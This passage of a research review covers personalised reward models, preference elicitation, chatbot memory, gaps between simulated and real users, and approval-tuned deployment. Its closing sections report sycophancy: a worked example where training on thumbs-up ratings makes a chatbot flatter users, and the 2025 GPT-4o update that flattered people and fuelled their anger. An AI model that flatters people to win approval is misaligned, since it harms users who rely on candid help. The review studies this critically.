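If the new answer has a similarity of 0.8 to an answer she chose and 0.3 to the one she rejected, that comparison contributes 0.5. If she had chosen the other answer, it would contribute −0.5. Swapping every label therefore reverses the sign of the adjustment. In the tests, swapping the labels changed 78% of this method's predictions, compared with 14% for models that had the history in the prompt.

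### How many people and how many comparisons

Barreto and colleagues proved a bound on the error of personal reward models that depends on both the number of training comparisons and the number of people who made them. Ten raters who each make 10,000 comparisons provide a lot of evidence about their own preferences, but possibly very little about anyone else's.

As in the small robot studies, a group of ten people may include nobody with a given unusual taste, and more comparisons from the same ten won't change that. In Barreto and colleagues' experiments with language models, the advantage of a personal model grew with the number of raters and how much they disagreed.

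Once the shared features are trained, researchers typically ask a new user for four to 50 comparisons. Wang and colleagues used four. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used nine to 50, depending on the data, and took 25 to 150 from each person who helped train the shared features. Extra comparisons can add little accuracy. In one *PerSPL* test with simulated users, going from ten comparisons per new user to 50 raised accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%.

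### Accuracy with simulated users

Wang and colleagues tested only simulated users. In their first test, half the users always preferred the more helpful answer and half always preferred the more honest one. The second test added users who cared about truthfulness or about following instructions. In the third, called PersonalLLM, each user's taste was a different mixture of ten existing reward models.

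| Percentage of choices predicted | Two types of user | Four types | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Latent variable | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| Text summary | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| History in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
| Personal weights, from a starting point chosen for fast adaptation | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| Test-time training | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

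These figures come from a small language model with half a billion parameters, and a model with one billion gave similar results. From four comparisons, test-time training learned a lot about users who have one simple, fixed rule, but much less about users with mixed tastes.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the set-up. On PersonalLLM, Xu and colleagues' pooled model predicted 89% of new users' choices, compared with 49% for Wang and colleagues'. Xu and colleagues used features from a much larger language model and prepared the benchmark differently. The simulated users in their version must have agreed about most answers, since a model that couldn't tell them apart was usually right.

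### Accuracy with real people

Xu and colleagues also used choices by real people, who compared summaries of Reddit posts or answers on Chatbot Arena, a website that shows visitors answers from two unnamed chatbots. The table gives accuracy for users whose choices were not used to train the shared features. Xu and colleagues tested two pooled models, one trained on the same comparisons and one off-the-shelf reward model, and the table shows whichever did better.

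| Data | Users | Comparisons per new user | Better pooled model | PerSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | Simulated | 9 | 89.0% | 95.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | Simulated, from real people's ratings | 10 | 67.4% | 71.2% |
| Reddit summaries | Real | 50 | 64.6% | 70.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real | 12 | 78.1% | 81.0% |

The latent-variable model predicted 57% of choices on Reddit and 62% on Chatbot Arena. It ran on GPT-2, a much older language model, so its low scores aren't good evidence against using latent variables.

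PerSPL also learns from answers that nobody has rated. This is difficult because comparisons fix only the difference between two scores. A model could score one pair of answers 101 and 100 and another pair 1 and 0, and get both comparisons right. It would then seem that the rejected answer with 100 is far better than the chosen answer with 1. PerSPL avoids this in four steps:

1. It trains on each person's comparisons, with a penalty that pushes the average score of every pair towards zero. The two pairs above would become 0.5 and −0.5.
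2. For each person, it fits a curve that converts a score into the probability that she would have chosen the answer.
3. It scores a large pool of unrated answers, labels those it is confident about as liked or disliked by her, and ignores the rest.
4. It trains a new model on the real comparisons and these labels together, and repeats the process.

For people in the training data, adding unrated answers lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. Most of the advantage over pooled models therefore came from elsewhere. On the Reddit data, for example, a version trained only on people's own comparisons predicted 69.7% of new users' choices.

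Eldagla and colleagues tested whether a personal model had learned anything about the individual. They predicted each person's hidden choices with her own weights and then with those of a randomly chosen other person. If the model has learned her tastes, her own weights should predict her choices better. This test is more direct than comparing a personal model with a pooled one, because the personal model could score higher just because the training methods differ in other ways.

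The first test used 60 artificial users with known tastes. These users disagreed on 37% of the pairs of answers, so no single ranking could satisfy everyone. A user's own weights were on average 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting that user's choices than another user's weights were.

They then used two collections of real choices: PRISM, whose participants Kirk and colleagues later invited back to try personalised chatbots, and Community Alignment, whose participants came from five countries. On both, the advantage of a person's own weights was about zero.

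The method also splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. On Community Alignment, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the off-the-shelf reward model it started from, and removing the personal part changed its accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Almost all of the gain came from a better estimate of what people had in common. The personal part also didn't improve predictions for the 37 people who had each supplied at least 250 comparisons.

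For 60 new users, fitting personal weights never improved on the shared ones.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

With five comparisons, the personal weights mostly fitted noise. To check that the method could detect real differences, Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite tastes in two groups of PRISM users by altering the numbers that represent the answers. This raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can detect strong differences in taste from about 15 comparisons per person, but it could still miss differences that are weak or that the language model's representation doesn't capture. Even among the artificial users, the method matched only about half to their own tastes rather than someone else's.

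Xu and colleagues used different data and a different method, so their gains with real people could still reflect individual tastes, but some of the gain could also come from better training. With 100 comparisons per person in the Reddit training data, their pooled model was no more accurate than the off-the-shelf model, so it wasn't a strong baseline. Predicting each user's choices with another user's weights would show how much of the gain comes from individual tastes.

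*TasteRoute* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, avoids this problem by testing pairs of videos about which two annotators disagreed. A pooled model makes the same prediction for both annotators, so it is right about one and wrong about the other, for an accuracy of 50%. A personal model can beat 50% only by telling the two annotators apart. The study's personal model reached 55.2%, a real but small improvement.

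Errors in the data can also make prediction look much easier than it is. While preparing LoRe for their comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found that its published code stored each chosen answer as plain text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could tell the two apart by the brackets alone. After they fixed this and another error in the code, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

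### Clicks, ratings and words

A click or a rating doesn't show why someone liked something. A person who gives a film five stars may have liked the director, the lead actor or the length. A system can sometimes work out the reason by *collaborative filtering*, which predicts what a person will like from the choices of people with similar histories. This is hard to do for new users because they have almost no history.

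A sentence such as "I like slow thrillers without much violence" directly gives a reason for someone's choices. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) compared predictions from records of which items people had interacted with, free-form descriptions of their preferences, and tables of features that a language model extracted from those descriptions. For people with short histories, predictions from text were much better than collaborative filtering, and they remained competitive as histories grew. The tables kept most of the useful information and were easier to inspect. Combining all three worked best, so the interaction records must contain something that the text leaves out. An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023), also supports using written preferences for people with little history.

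A person's own description can contain information about them that four comparisons don't, but a summary of those comparisons can't. This may explain the apparent conflict between this result and that of Wang and colleagues, who found that text summaries hardly beat a pooled model.

The quality of the description matters too. *End-to-end Training for Recommendation with Language-based User Profiles* (2024) found that language models without special training write profiles that lead to poor recommendations. Training the model to write profiles that improve recommendations made the results as good as those of methods that describe each user by a list of numbers. A profile that improves predictions may not match how the user would describe herself, so she should be able to correct it.

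Text a person wrote for other purposes can also be evidence of their preferences. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) trained a small network to choose among a language model's drafts using a profile of the user, without asking for any comparisons. On one benchmark, it matched methods that learn from users' comparisons. Ma and colleagues measured success by how much the chosen draft overlapped with what the user had written. This makes sense for imitating someone's style, but it is a weaker measure of preference, since someone who writes clumsy emails may want an assistant because it writes better ones.

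### A predicted win rate of 65%

In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much a chatbot service could gain from knowing its users' tastes. They fitted a version of the Boltzmann choice model to about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). The model includes features such as length, tables, emoji and links, and a factual accuracy score that a language model gave to each answer. Voters could also reject both answers, which ordinary comparisons don't allow.

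The average voter cared most about accuracy, but many people's style preferences differed from the average. The average voter would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without a table 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of people prefer the answer without the table.

Fradkin and colleagues then simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from these estimates. For each of about 4,900 prompts, they had one answer from each of ten chatbots. They tested several ways of choosing among these answers against a baseline of always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten on average.

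| How the service chooses | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Best of ten answers for the average person | 54% |
| Best of ten answers for this user, with her tastes known exactly | 65% |
| Best of ten answers for this user, after 40 comparisons | 60% |
| One chatbot per user, chosen after 40 comparisons | 53% |

After ten comparisons, the service had closed 29% of the gap between knowing nothing about a user's tastes and knowing them exactly, and after 40 it had closed 58%. Part of the advantage comes from having ten answers to choose from rather than ten different chatbots. When all ten answers came from Gemini and the user's tastes were known, the predicted win rate was 61%.

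The service could also tell Gemini what the user likes. Fradkin and colleagues turned each simulated user's strongest tastes into at most four instructions, such as a request for concise answers. This gave a predicted win rate of 68%, but 42% of the improvement came from adding links. Links raise the predicted score whether or not they work, so real users might like these answers less than predicted.

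The model that estimated people's tastes also scored the results, without any real person comparing the answers. It assumes that tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't confirm this, because they treated every vote as if it came from a different person. Single votes would look the same whether 42% of people always dislike tables or everybody dislikes them on 42% of occasions, depending on the question or their mood. Only in the first case could a service learn each person's lasting preference and leave tables out for those who dislike them. We would expect Eldagla and colleagues' result in the second case, although stable tastes that their method failed to detect could also produce it.

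### People the models serve badly

A model's average accuracy can rise while it gets worse for some people. Suppose it correctly predicts 80% of choices for each of nine users and 40% for a tenth, for an average of 76%. If an update raises the nine to 82% and lowers the tenth to 32%, the average rises to 77%. A developer who looks only at the average would approve the update.

Personal reward models are most likely to mispredict the choices of people with unusual tastes, because the shared features come from everyone else's choices. For example, someone who uses a screen reader might find tables tiresome. If hardly anyone else in the data minded tables, the model may have no feature for them, so no choice of weights could express her dislike. This could help explain why *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found lower accuracy for people whose opinions differed from others'.

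In *TasteRoute*, too, personalisation apparently helped people most when someone else shared their taste. The study measured how often the system picked the video generator that each person liked best, in 120 groups of annotators. In the 54 groups where at least two people had the same favourite, personalisation raised this rate from 36.7% to 50.1%. In the other 66 groups, the rate rose only from 25.9% to 28.7%, which could be due to chance.

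Heavy users can also have more influence on the shared features. Eldagla and colleagues' method counts every comparison equally, so a person who makes 500 has ten times the influence of someone who makes 50. A developer could give each person equal weight instead, but the features would then depend more on people who have provided little data about their tastes.

Occasional users are also often missing from the tests. Xu and colleagues kept only the 38 people from Chatbot Arena with at least 25 training comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues required at least 50 usable comparisons from each Community Alignment participant. Their results may not apply to someone who uses a chatbot twice a month and never rates its responses.

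### Limits that apply to everyone

A developer may want some standards to apply whatever a person's choices suggest, such as never recommending a dangerous dose of medicine. The developer can add a safety penalty to everyone's reward function, but a strong personal taste can outweigh it. Suppose the penalty for a dangerous answer is 2, and a user gives detail a weight of 5. A dangerous answer with a detail score of 0.9 gets 5 × 0.9 − 2 = 2.5, while a safe answer with a detail score of 0.3 gets 5 × 0.3 = 1.5.

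Restricting the weights can prevent a personal reward model from preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so each person's reward is a weighted average of the shared features. If every feature scores the dangerous answer below the safe one, every user's reward function will too. The guarantee fails if even one feature favours the dangerous answer, because a user could have all her weight on that feature. The restriction also limits which harmless tastes the model can represent. Eldagla and colleagues' more flexible weights avoid this limit but offer no such guarantee. In their simplest version, which has one feature, the fitted weights completely reversed the shared ranking for 13 of 1,000 users.

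A separate filter is more reliable because it removes answers that break the shared rules before the system ranks the rest for the user, so her weights can't bring a dangerous answer back. Prabhakar and Billard's personal safety margins for robots follow the same principle. The filter still has to recognise dangerous answers, and it may not learn to do this from people's everyday choices. Eldagla and colleagues found that the ranking they learned from Community Alignment matched a direction for safety in the language model's representation no better than it would match many random directions. The off-the-shelf reward model had clearly matched the safety direction. These measurements depend partly on which language model wrote the examples of safe and unsafe text.

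Fradkin and colleagues assumed that nobody prefers a less accurate answer when everything else is equal. Under this assumption, they estimated that 16% of people give accuracy no weight. Without it, the model fitted the votes just as well, and about 10% of people appeared to mildly prefer less accurate answers. These people may care less about facts, or they may not have noticed the errors. A service that treated their votes as their true preferences could give its least accurate answers to the people who are least likely to notice mistakes.

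### From recorded pairs to new answers

In most of these tests, a personal model only has to predict which of two answers someone chose. A chatbot that uses the model must find a good answer among many possible ones, including kinds that nobody has rated. Ma and colleagues found that this is much harder for general-purpose reward models. As the researchers generated more drafts, the best draft kept getting closer to what the user had written, but the drafts that the reward models picked stopped improving almost immediately. Having more drafts makes it more likely that a poor one gets a high score by mistake.

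Pairwise accuracy also counts every error equally, so recommending a bulleted list to someone who prefers paragraphs lowers the score as much as recommending a peanut recipe to someone with an allergy. It doesn't test how well the model estimates its chance of being wrong, and an assistant needs that estimate to decide when to ask. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence is much safer to act on than one that makes the same predictions with 99% confidence.

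People are also inconsistent, so no model can predict all of their choices. A model that predicts 70% of someone's choices has little room to improve if she would repeat only 75% of them when shown the same pairs again, but a lot of room if she would repeat 95%. Researchers can measure this consistency by asking some questions twice. To find out whether she likes what a personalised chatbot writes for her, they have to let her use it.

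## Tests of conversational assistants that ask, remember and adapt

Most people tell a chatbot what they want, reply to its questions and complain when it gets something wrong, but never compare pairs of its answers. A chatbot can learn from these conversations by asking questions before it answers and keeping notes for next time. Its developer can also train it on how whole conversations turn out, instead of on single answers. Researchers have tested all of these methods, though often on simulated users.

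### Five minutes of questions

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 ask people about matters on which opinions differ. Each of the 388 participants was given one topic: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They answered questions for five minutes and then judged new cases. GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from the conversation.

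GPT-4 made up examples for some groups of participants to judge, and asked other groups either yes-or-no questions or open ones. The researchers told it to ask informative questions that were easy to answer, so it didn't calculate the expected information gain of each question. For comparison, other participants wrote a paragraph describing what they wanted or rated existing articles.

The researchers measured how much, and how quickly, GPT-4 raised the probability it gave to people's real answers. Yes-or-no questions did better than the written paragraph on all three topics, although the study had too few participants to rule out chance on the loaf of bread topic. On the articles topic, open questions did significantly better than rating examples. People generally found answering questions less demanding than writing the paragraph.

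People don't always describe their own preferences accurately. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with participants' paragraphs than with no information. This could be noise, but one participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk and then accepted one ending in .edu.

All the participants had agreed to answer questions for five minutes, so the study doesn't test whether a chatbot can identify when a question is worth the interruption.

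### Rewarding what happens next

Chatbot training usually scores each reply on its own, which gives a chatbot little reason to ask anything. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead score a reply by the conversation that follows it:

reward = average over possible continuations of (task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + engagement)

Tokens are the pieces of words that the user has to read and write, and λ sets the penalty for each one. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.

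Suppose someone asks for help with a speech, and λ, the penalty per token, is 0.0005. If the chatbot writes a draft at once, it gets the tone wrong, and the corrections bring the conversation to 1,200 tokens. With a success score of 0.35 and an engagement score of 0.5, the reward is 0.35 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 0.25. If it asks about the tone first, the conversation takes 800 tokens, success is 0.40 and engagement is 0.8, so the reward is 0.40 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 0.8. Training therefore makes the chatbot more likely to ask.

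People can't continue every training conversation several times, so GPT-4o-mini, given the user's goal, plays the user for the next few turns. Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, this way and compared it with the original model, with and without an instruction to ask questions. The table gives the results with simulated users for one version of the trained model.

| | Untrained | Told to ask questions | Trained |
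|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Engagement on the document task (0–100) | 46 | 62 | 92 |

Engagement rose far more than document quality, which is unsurprising because the reward included a language model's rating of engagement.

Wu and colleagues then recruited 201 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three chatbots. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained chatbot, and people finished 10.4% sooner than with the untrained one and 15.6% sooner than with the one instructed to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. One participant complained that the untrained chatbot "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another said the trained chatbot asked for information they had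 already given.

Training with simulated users therefore helped real people here. However, everyone had to continue the conversation for at least eight turns, which suits a chatbot that asks questions better than one that gives a quick draft. The training also made the chatbot ask unnecessary questions more often. In a separate test, a version trained on coding asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, but also on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

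The chatbot learned habits that suit simulated users in general, and it carries no information from one conversation to the next. It would need a memory to learn that a particular person dislikes questions.

### Notes kept between sessions

In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) gave chatbots a written memory. After each session, a language model rereads the conversation and updates notes on what the user prefers, when each preference applies and how to satisfy it. The chatbot gets these notes at the start of the next session. Before each reply, a language model also picks out the notes relevant to the current request.

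The notes are about 100 times shorter than the full record of 20 sessions. On a set of medical questions, the chatbot solved slightly fewer problems with the full record than with no memory.

Mehri and colleagues tested the notes with 100 simulated users, who each brought 20 problems from each of five sets. Each user had three preferences, such as replies of at most three sentences or a summary at the end. Only the user could see the problem, and the result depended on the user's draft answer. The user could update this draft only after a reply that met all three preferences. Otherwise, the user had to say which preference the assistant had broken and wait for a better reply.

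| Llama-3.3-70B, average over five sets of problems | Problems solved | Times the user restated a preference | Messages per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 41.8% | 2.98 | 16.0 |
| Mem0, an existing memory system | 43.3% | 2.19 | 15.1 |
| Notes | 46.4% | 1.96 | 14.5 |
| Told the preferences in advance | 46.3% | 1.61 | 14.2 |
| Users with no preferences | 62.3% | – | 12.4 |

The notes worked about as well as telling the chatbot the preferences, probably because they also recorded how to satisfy those preferences. Mem0 tended to store facts about the problems instead.

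The chatbot's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower when users had preferences, and the notes recovered fewer than five of those points. The benchmark exaggerates this drop, because someone who likes bullet points can still use a correct answer in paragraphs, as Mehri and colleagues acknowledge.

Poor notes can lower a model's success rate. A smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, solved 36.2% of problems without memory and 35.2% with it. The researchers then trained it to write better notes by rewarding notes that covered every message in which a user had stated a preference. Its success rate rose to 39.6%.

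They also tested the notes with 19 university volunteers, who solved three problems in a row with and without memory. In the third session of a test that mixed writing, maths and coding, the typical conversation took four turns with memory and eight without. Average satisfaction was 4.3 out of 5 with memory and 2.5 without. Some volunteers noticed that the notes worked less well than repeating a preference during the session.

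The researchers gave the volunteers preferences to enforce, although the volunteers could add their own. Like the tests with simulated users, this study mainly shows that a chatbot can remember rules someone has stated, and it gives much less evidence about whether a chatbot can work out a preference nobody has mentioned.

### Fifty real users

People who chat for their own purposes rarely state rules for how they want answers. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied 550 conversations by 50 real users, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They divided personalisation into three stages: finding lasting facts about a user, choosing those relevant to a new request, and using them in the answer. Three paid annotators judged each stage.

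In the first stage, a language model read each user's conversations and listed the user's attributes, such as being a Java developer or preferring bullet points. The annotators checked 1,983 attributes from 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users from three existing benchmarks. They judged an additional 22% of attributes problematic when the conversations were real.

The model's most common error was inferring a lasting trait from one request. For example, it concluded from a single translation request that a user was learning French. When GPT-5.4 classified the 1,225 attributes that annotators doubted or rejected, it attributed 54% to this error, 20% to too little evidence and 16% to confusing the task with the person. An example of the last error is crediting a user with five years of marketing experience because a fictional cover letter mentioned it.

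A rough calculation shows why one request is weak evidence. Suppose 5% of users are learning French, and that in any month half of the learners and a tenth of everyone else ask for a French translation. After one request, the probability that the user is a learner is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.21

If she asks again the next month, the probability that she is learning French rises to 0.57. An assistant that noted "is learning French" after the first request would usually be wrong, and the note would have no rationality parameter to show how weak the evidence was.

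Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to check each attribute against the excerpt it came from. The classifier sends doubtful attributes back to the first model, which revises or removes them. In a test on 250 attributes, this raised the share that annotators accepted from 58% to above 90%. The classifier caught 93% of the problematic attributes. About four in ten of the attributes it flagged were fine, but this does little harm because the first model can keep them or soften the wording.

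An attribute can pass the check without being true or useful. For example, "Has asked for a French translation" would pass, but it would seldom help a chatbot write a better answer.

In the second stage, annotators and five language models decided which attributes should affect the answer to a new request. People marked about 20% as relevant, and the models marked 40% to 60%. The models also agreed with one another more than with people. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.60 between models, 0.43 between people and 0.30 between a model and a person. A developer who used several models to check one another could therefore miss errors that the models share.

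One small model selected a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music. After Zhang and colleagues trained the model on the annotators' majority votes, the share of its selections that people agreed with rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant attributes it found fell from 94% to 67%.

In the third stage, the five models wrote answers using only attributes that most annotators had called relevant. The annotators compared these with generic answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. In 54.6% of cases, they judged the personalised answer no better than the generic one. Their ratings averaged 3.18. When the models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

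Some of the models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned an attribute outright, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made almost no difference to the human ratings. Reward models trained on the human ratings didn't solve the problem, because their scores correlated with people's at only about 0.3.

The annotators were judging on behalf of strangers, so they couldn't know whether a user was learning French or would have liked an answer that took it into account. They also often disagreed with one another. The study gives good evidence that models overreach, but weaker evidence about how much the users themselves would gain from personalised answers.

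### Where simulated users differ from people

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) recorded 909 conversations between 107 people and nine chatbots. In maths tutoring, people's messages averaged 16 words, while GPT-4o's messages when playing a student averaged around 90. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of the person it was imitating reduced its average to 24.

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared real and simulated users on more than length. They had a language model describe how the user behaved in 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They then gave the same goals to 24 simulated users and described those users' behaviour in the same way. A program grouped similar descriptions and compared how often each kind of behaviour occurred among real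 and simulated users.

Two sets of real users differed by 0.03 on coding, on a measure where zero means identical behaviour, while the closest simulated user, Gemini 3.1 Pro, differed from them by 0.25. The gap was larger for writing. On coding, Gemini was good at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors, but it didn't reproduce people's curt instructions, and it added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users rarely showed. Larger models didn't reliably behave more like people. Mixing two simulated users who behaved differently helped only slightly.

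Simulated users also make an assistant's job easier. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulated users play customers in the same 165 tasks, such as changing a flight. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at the start and seldom seemed unsure. When the assistant made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people would object. The assistant succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people, and the simulated customers rated it more generously. On a scale of similarity to people from 0 to 100, the best simulated customer scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 compared with one another.

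This is a serious problem for tests of preference learning, because objections are some of the best evidence an assistant gets. The simulated users in MultiSessionCollab have the opposite fault, because they complain every time the assistant ignores a preference. A real person might complain once, put up with it or leave.

An average can hide these differences. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shopping tasks by how often an assistant had succeeded with a simulated customer in five attempts. Its average success rate was 50% with the simulated customer and 45% with people in the United States. But with people it succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five.

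Luck explains part of this, because a task can fail five times in a row without being impossible. If all success rates were equally likely beforehand, tasks that failed all five times would have an average true success rate of 14%, which accounts for nearly half of the gap between 0% and 31%. Luck accounts for very little of the gap between 60% and 39%.

Seshadri and colleagues also found that the same assistant's success rate on the full set of shopping tasks varied from 67% to 76% depending on which simulated customer was used. With real people, the assistant succeeded 51% of the time for white speakers of Standard American English and 39% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customer also predicted results less accurately for the second group, so a developer who tested only with simulated customers would not see which people the assistant served worst.

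More realistic simulated users can expose weaknesses in assistants, but they may still judge them unfairly. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), assistants appear to perform substantially worse with simulated users trained on real people's messages than with the usual cooperative ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which simulated users gave one assistant more favourable feedback than it deserved. This bias changed the assistants' scores and ranking, but none of four existing sets of checks on simulated users detected it.

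Dou and colleagues report the most favourable evidence. They averaged ratings for each chatbot at each difficulty level or for each type of document, then compared those from conversations with simulated users with those given by people. With detailed profiles, the correlation rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents, at less than 3% of the cost of using people. However, the profiles came from the same conversations the program was trying to reproduce, which a developer wouldn't have for a new user. Averaging also removes individual differences, which were large. When two people wrote about the same topic with the same chatbot, their ratings of the conversation differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

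### Which disagreements have an explanation

MultiSessionCollab's notes made conversations shorter and more successful, while Zhang and colleagues' annotators saw little benefit from personalised answers. Much of this difference comes from the design of the studies, so both results can be right. MultiSessionCollab's users stated their preferences, which applied to most replies and were the same in every session. The models in Zhang and colleagues' study had to guess lasting traits from whatever the users happened to be doing, which is much harder than remembering a stated rule.

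Study design also explains why simulated users can be useful in one study and misleading in another. They only need to rate better chatbots higher to rank them correctly, but they have to behave much more like real people to predict a success rate or one person's opinion. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment with personalised chatbots, for example, simulated participants reproduced the overall ranking but not individual judgments.

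CollabLLM's success with real people may have a similar explanation. Most people who ask for a document in vague terms will benefit from a question about its tone. A chatbot can learn this by training with a crude simulated user, although it can't learn what one unusual person wants that way.

Other disagreements are harder to explain. In Mehri, Laban and colleagues' coding test, HumanLM-opinion, a model trained to imitate users, was almost as close to real people as the best general-purpose models. But in Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, it scored only 46.9, far below the best. The tasks and measures differ in many ways, and neither study shows which difference matters. The gap between speakers of the two American dialects is also unexplained. It remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task.

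It is also unclear why Zhang and colleagues' annotators saw little benefit even from attributes they had called relevant. The annotators may have missed improvements that the users would have noticed, or most requests may have an answer that suits nearly everyone. The second explanation fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that personal tuning brought only a marginal gain when people judged chatbots for themselves, but those chatbots learned from ratings, not written attributes. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people to check the attributes a model has inferred about them and then compare personalised and generic answers to their own requests.

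## What happens when deployed systems are tuned to approval and clicks

Chatbots and social media feeds in everyday use collect far more feedback than any experiment, and it comes from people pursuing their own goals. Most of it is thumbs-up ratings, clicks and replies. These take almost no effort to give, but they record a person's reaction in the moment, which can differ from what that person would endorse a month later.

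Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A candid reply gets a thumbs-up 60% of the time, and a flattering one 70%. The candid reply is worth 3 to her in the long run because she fixes the plan, while the flattering reply is worth −2. Before training, the chatbot flatters her one time in ten. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(k × approval rate) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where a larger k means stronger optimisation.

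| | Chance of flattery | Thumbs-up rate | Average long-run value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 61% | 2.5 |
| k = 10 | 23% | 62% | 1.8 |
| k = 50 | 94% | 69% | −1.7 |

The ratings improve in every row while the chatbot becomes less useful to her. Ratings are still good evidence about many other replies, since a wrong answer she notices is bad for her and gets a thumbs-down. But once training has removed the obvious mistakes, more of the remaining gain in approval comes from replies that people like but that serve them worse in the long run. People also approve of bad work when they can't see what went wrong, as in the earlier example of an assistant that hides installation errors.

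### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

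The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback and memory. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable replies.

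Before release, the automated tests of behaviour generally looked fine, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the new training rewarded, so it was poorly suited to revealing sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company released the new version because users had responded well.

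Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. These plans date from spring 2025 and don't show how the company uses ratings today.

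The episode is good evidence that the update as a whole made the model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about the ratings' role, because several things changed at once. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report testing the same update without the new reward signal.

### How people rate conversations that may mislead them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that could weaken people's own judgment. They analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer chatbot made by Anthropic, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for three risks:

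- the user may come to believe something false
- the user may hand moral judgments over to the chatbot
- the user may hand over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner

The researchers call these risks *disempowerment potential* because they can seldom tell from a transcript what someone values or what she did next. Depending on others for advice doesn't count as harm in itself.

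The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. False beliefs seemed to arise mainly when the chatbot endorsed what the user already thought, and rarely when it made something up.

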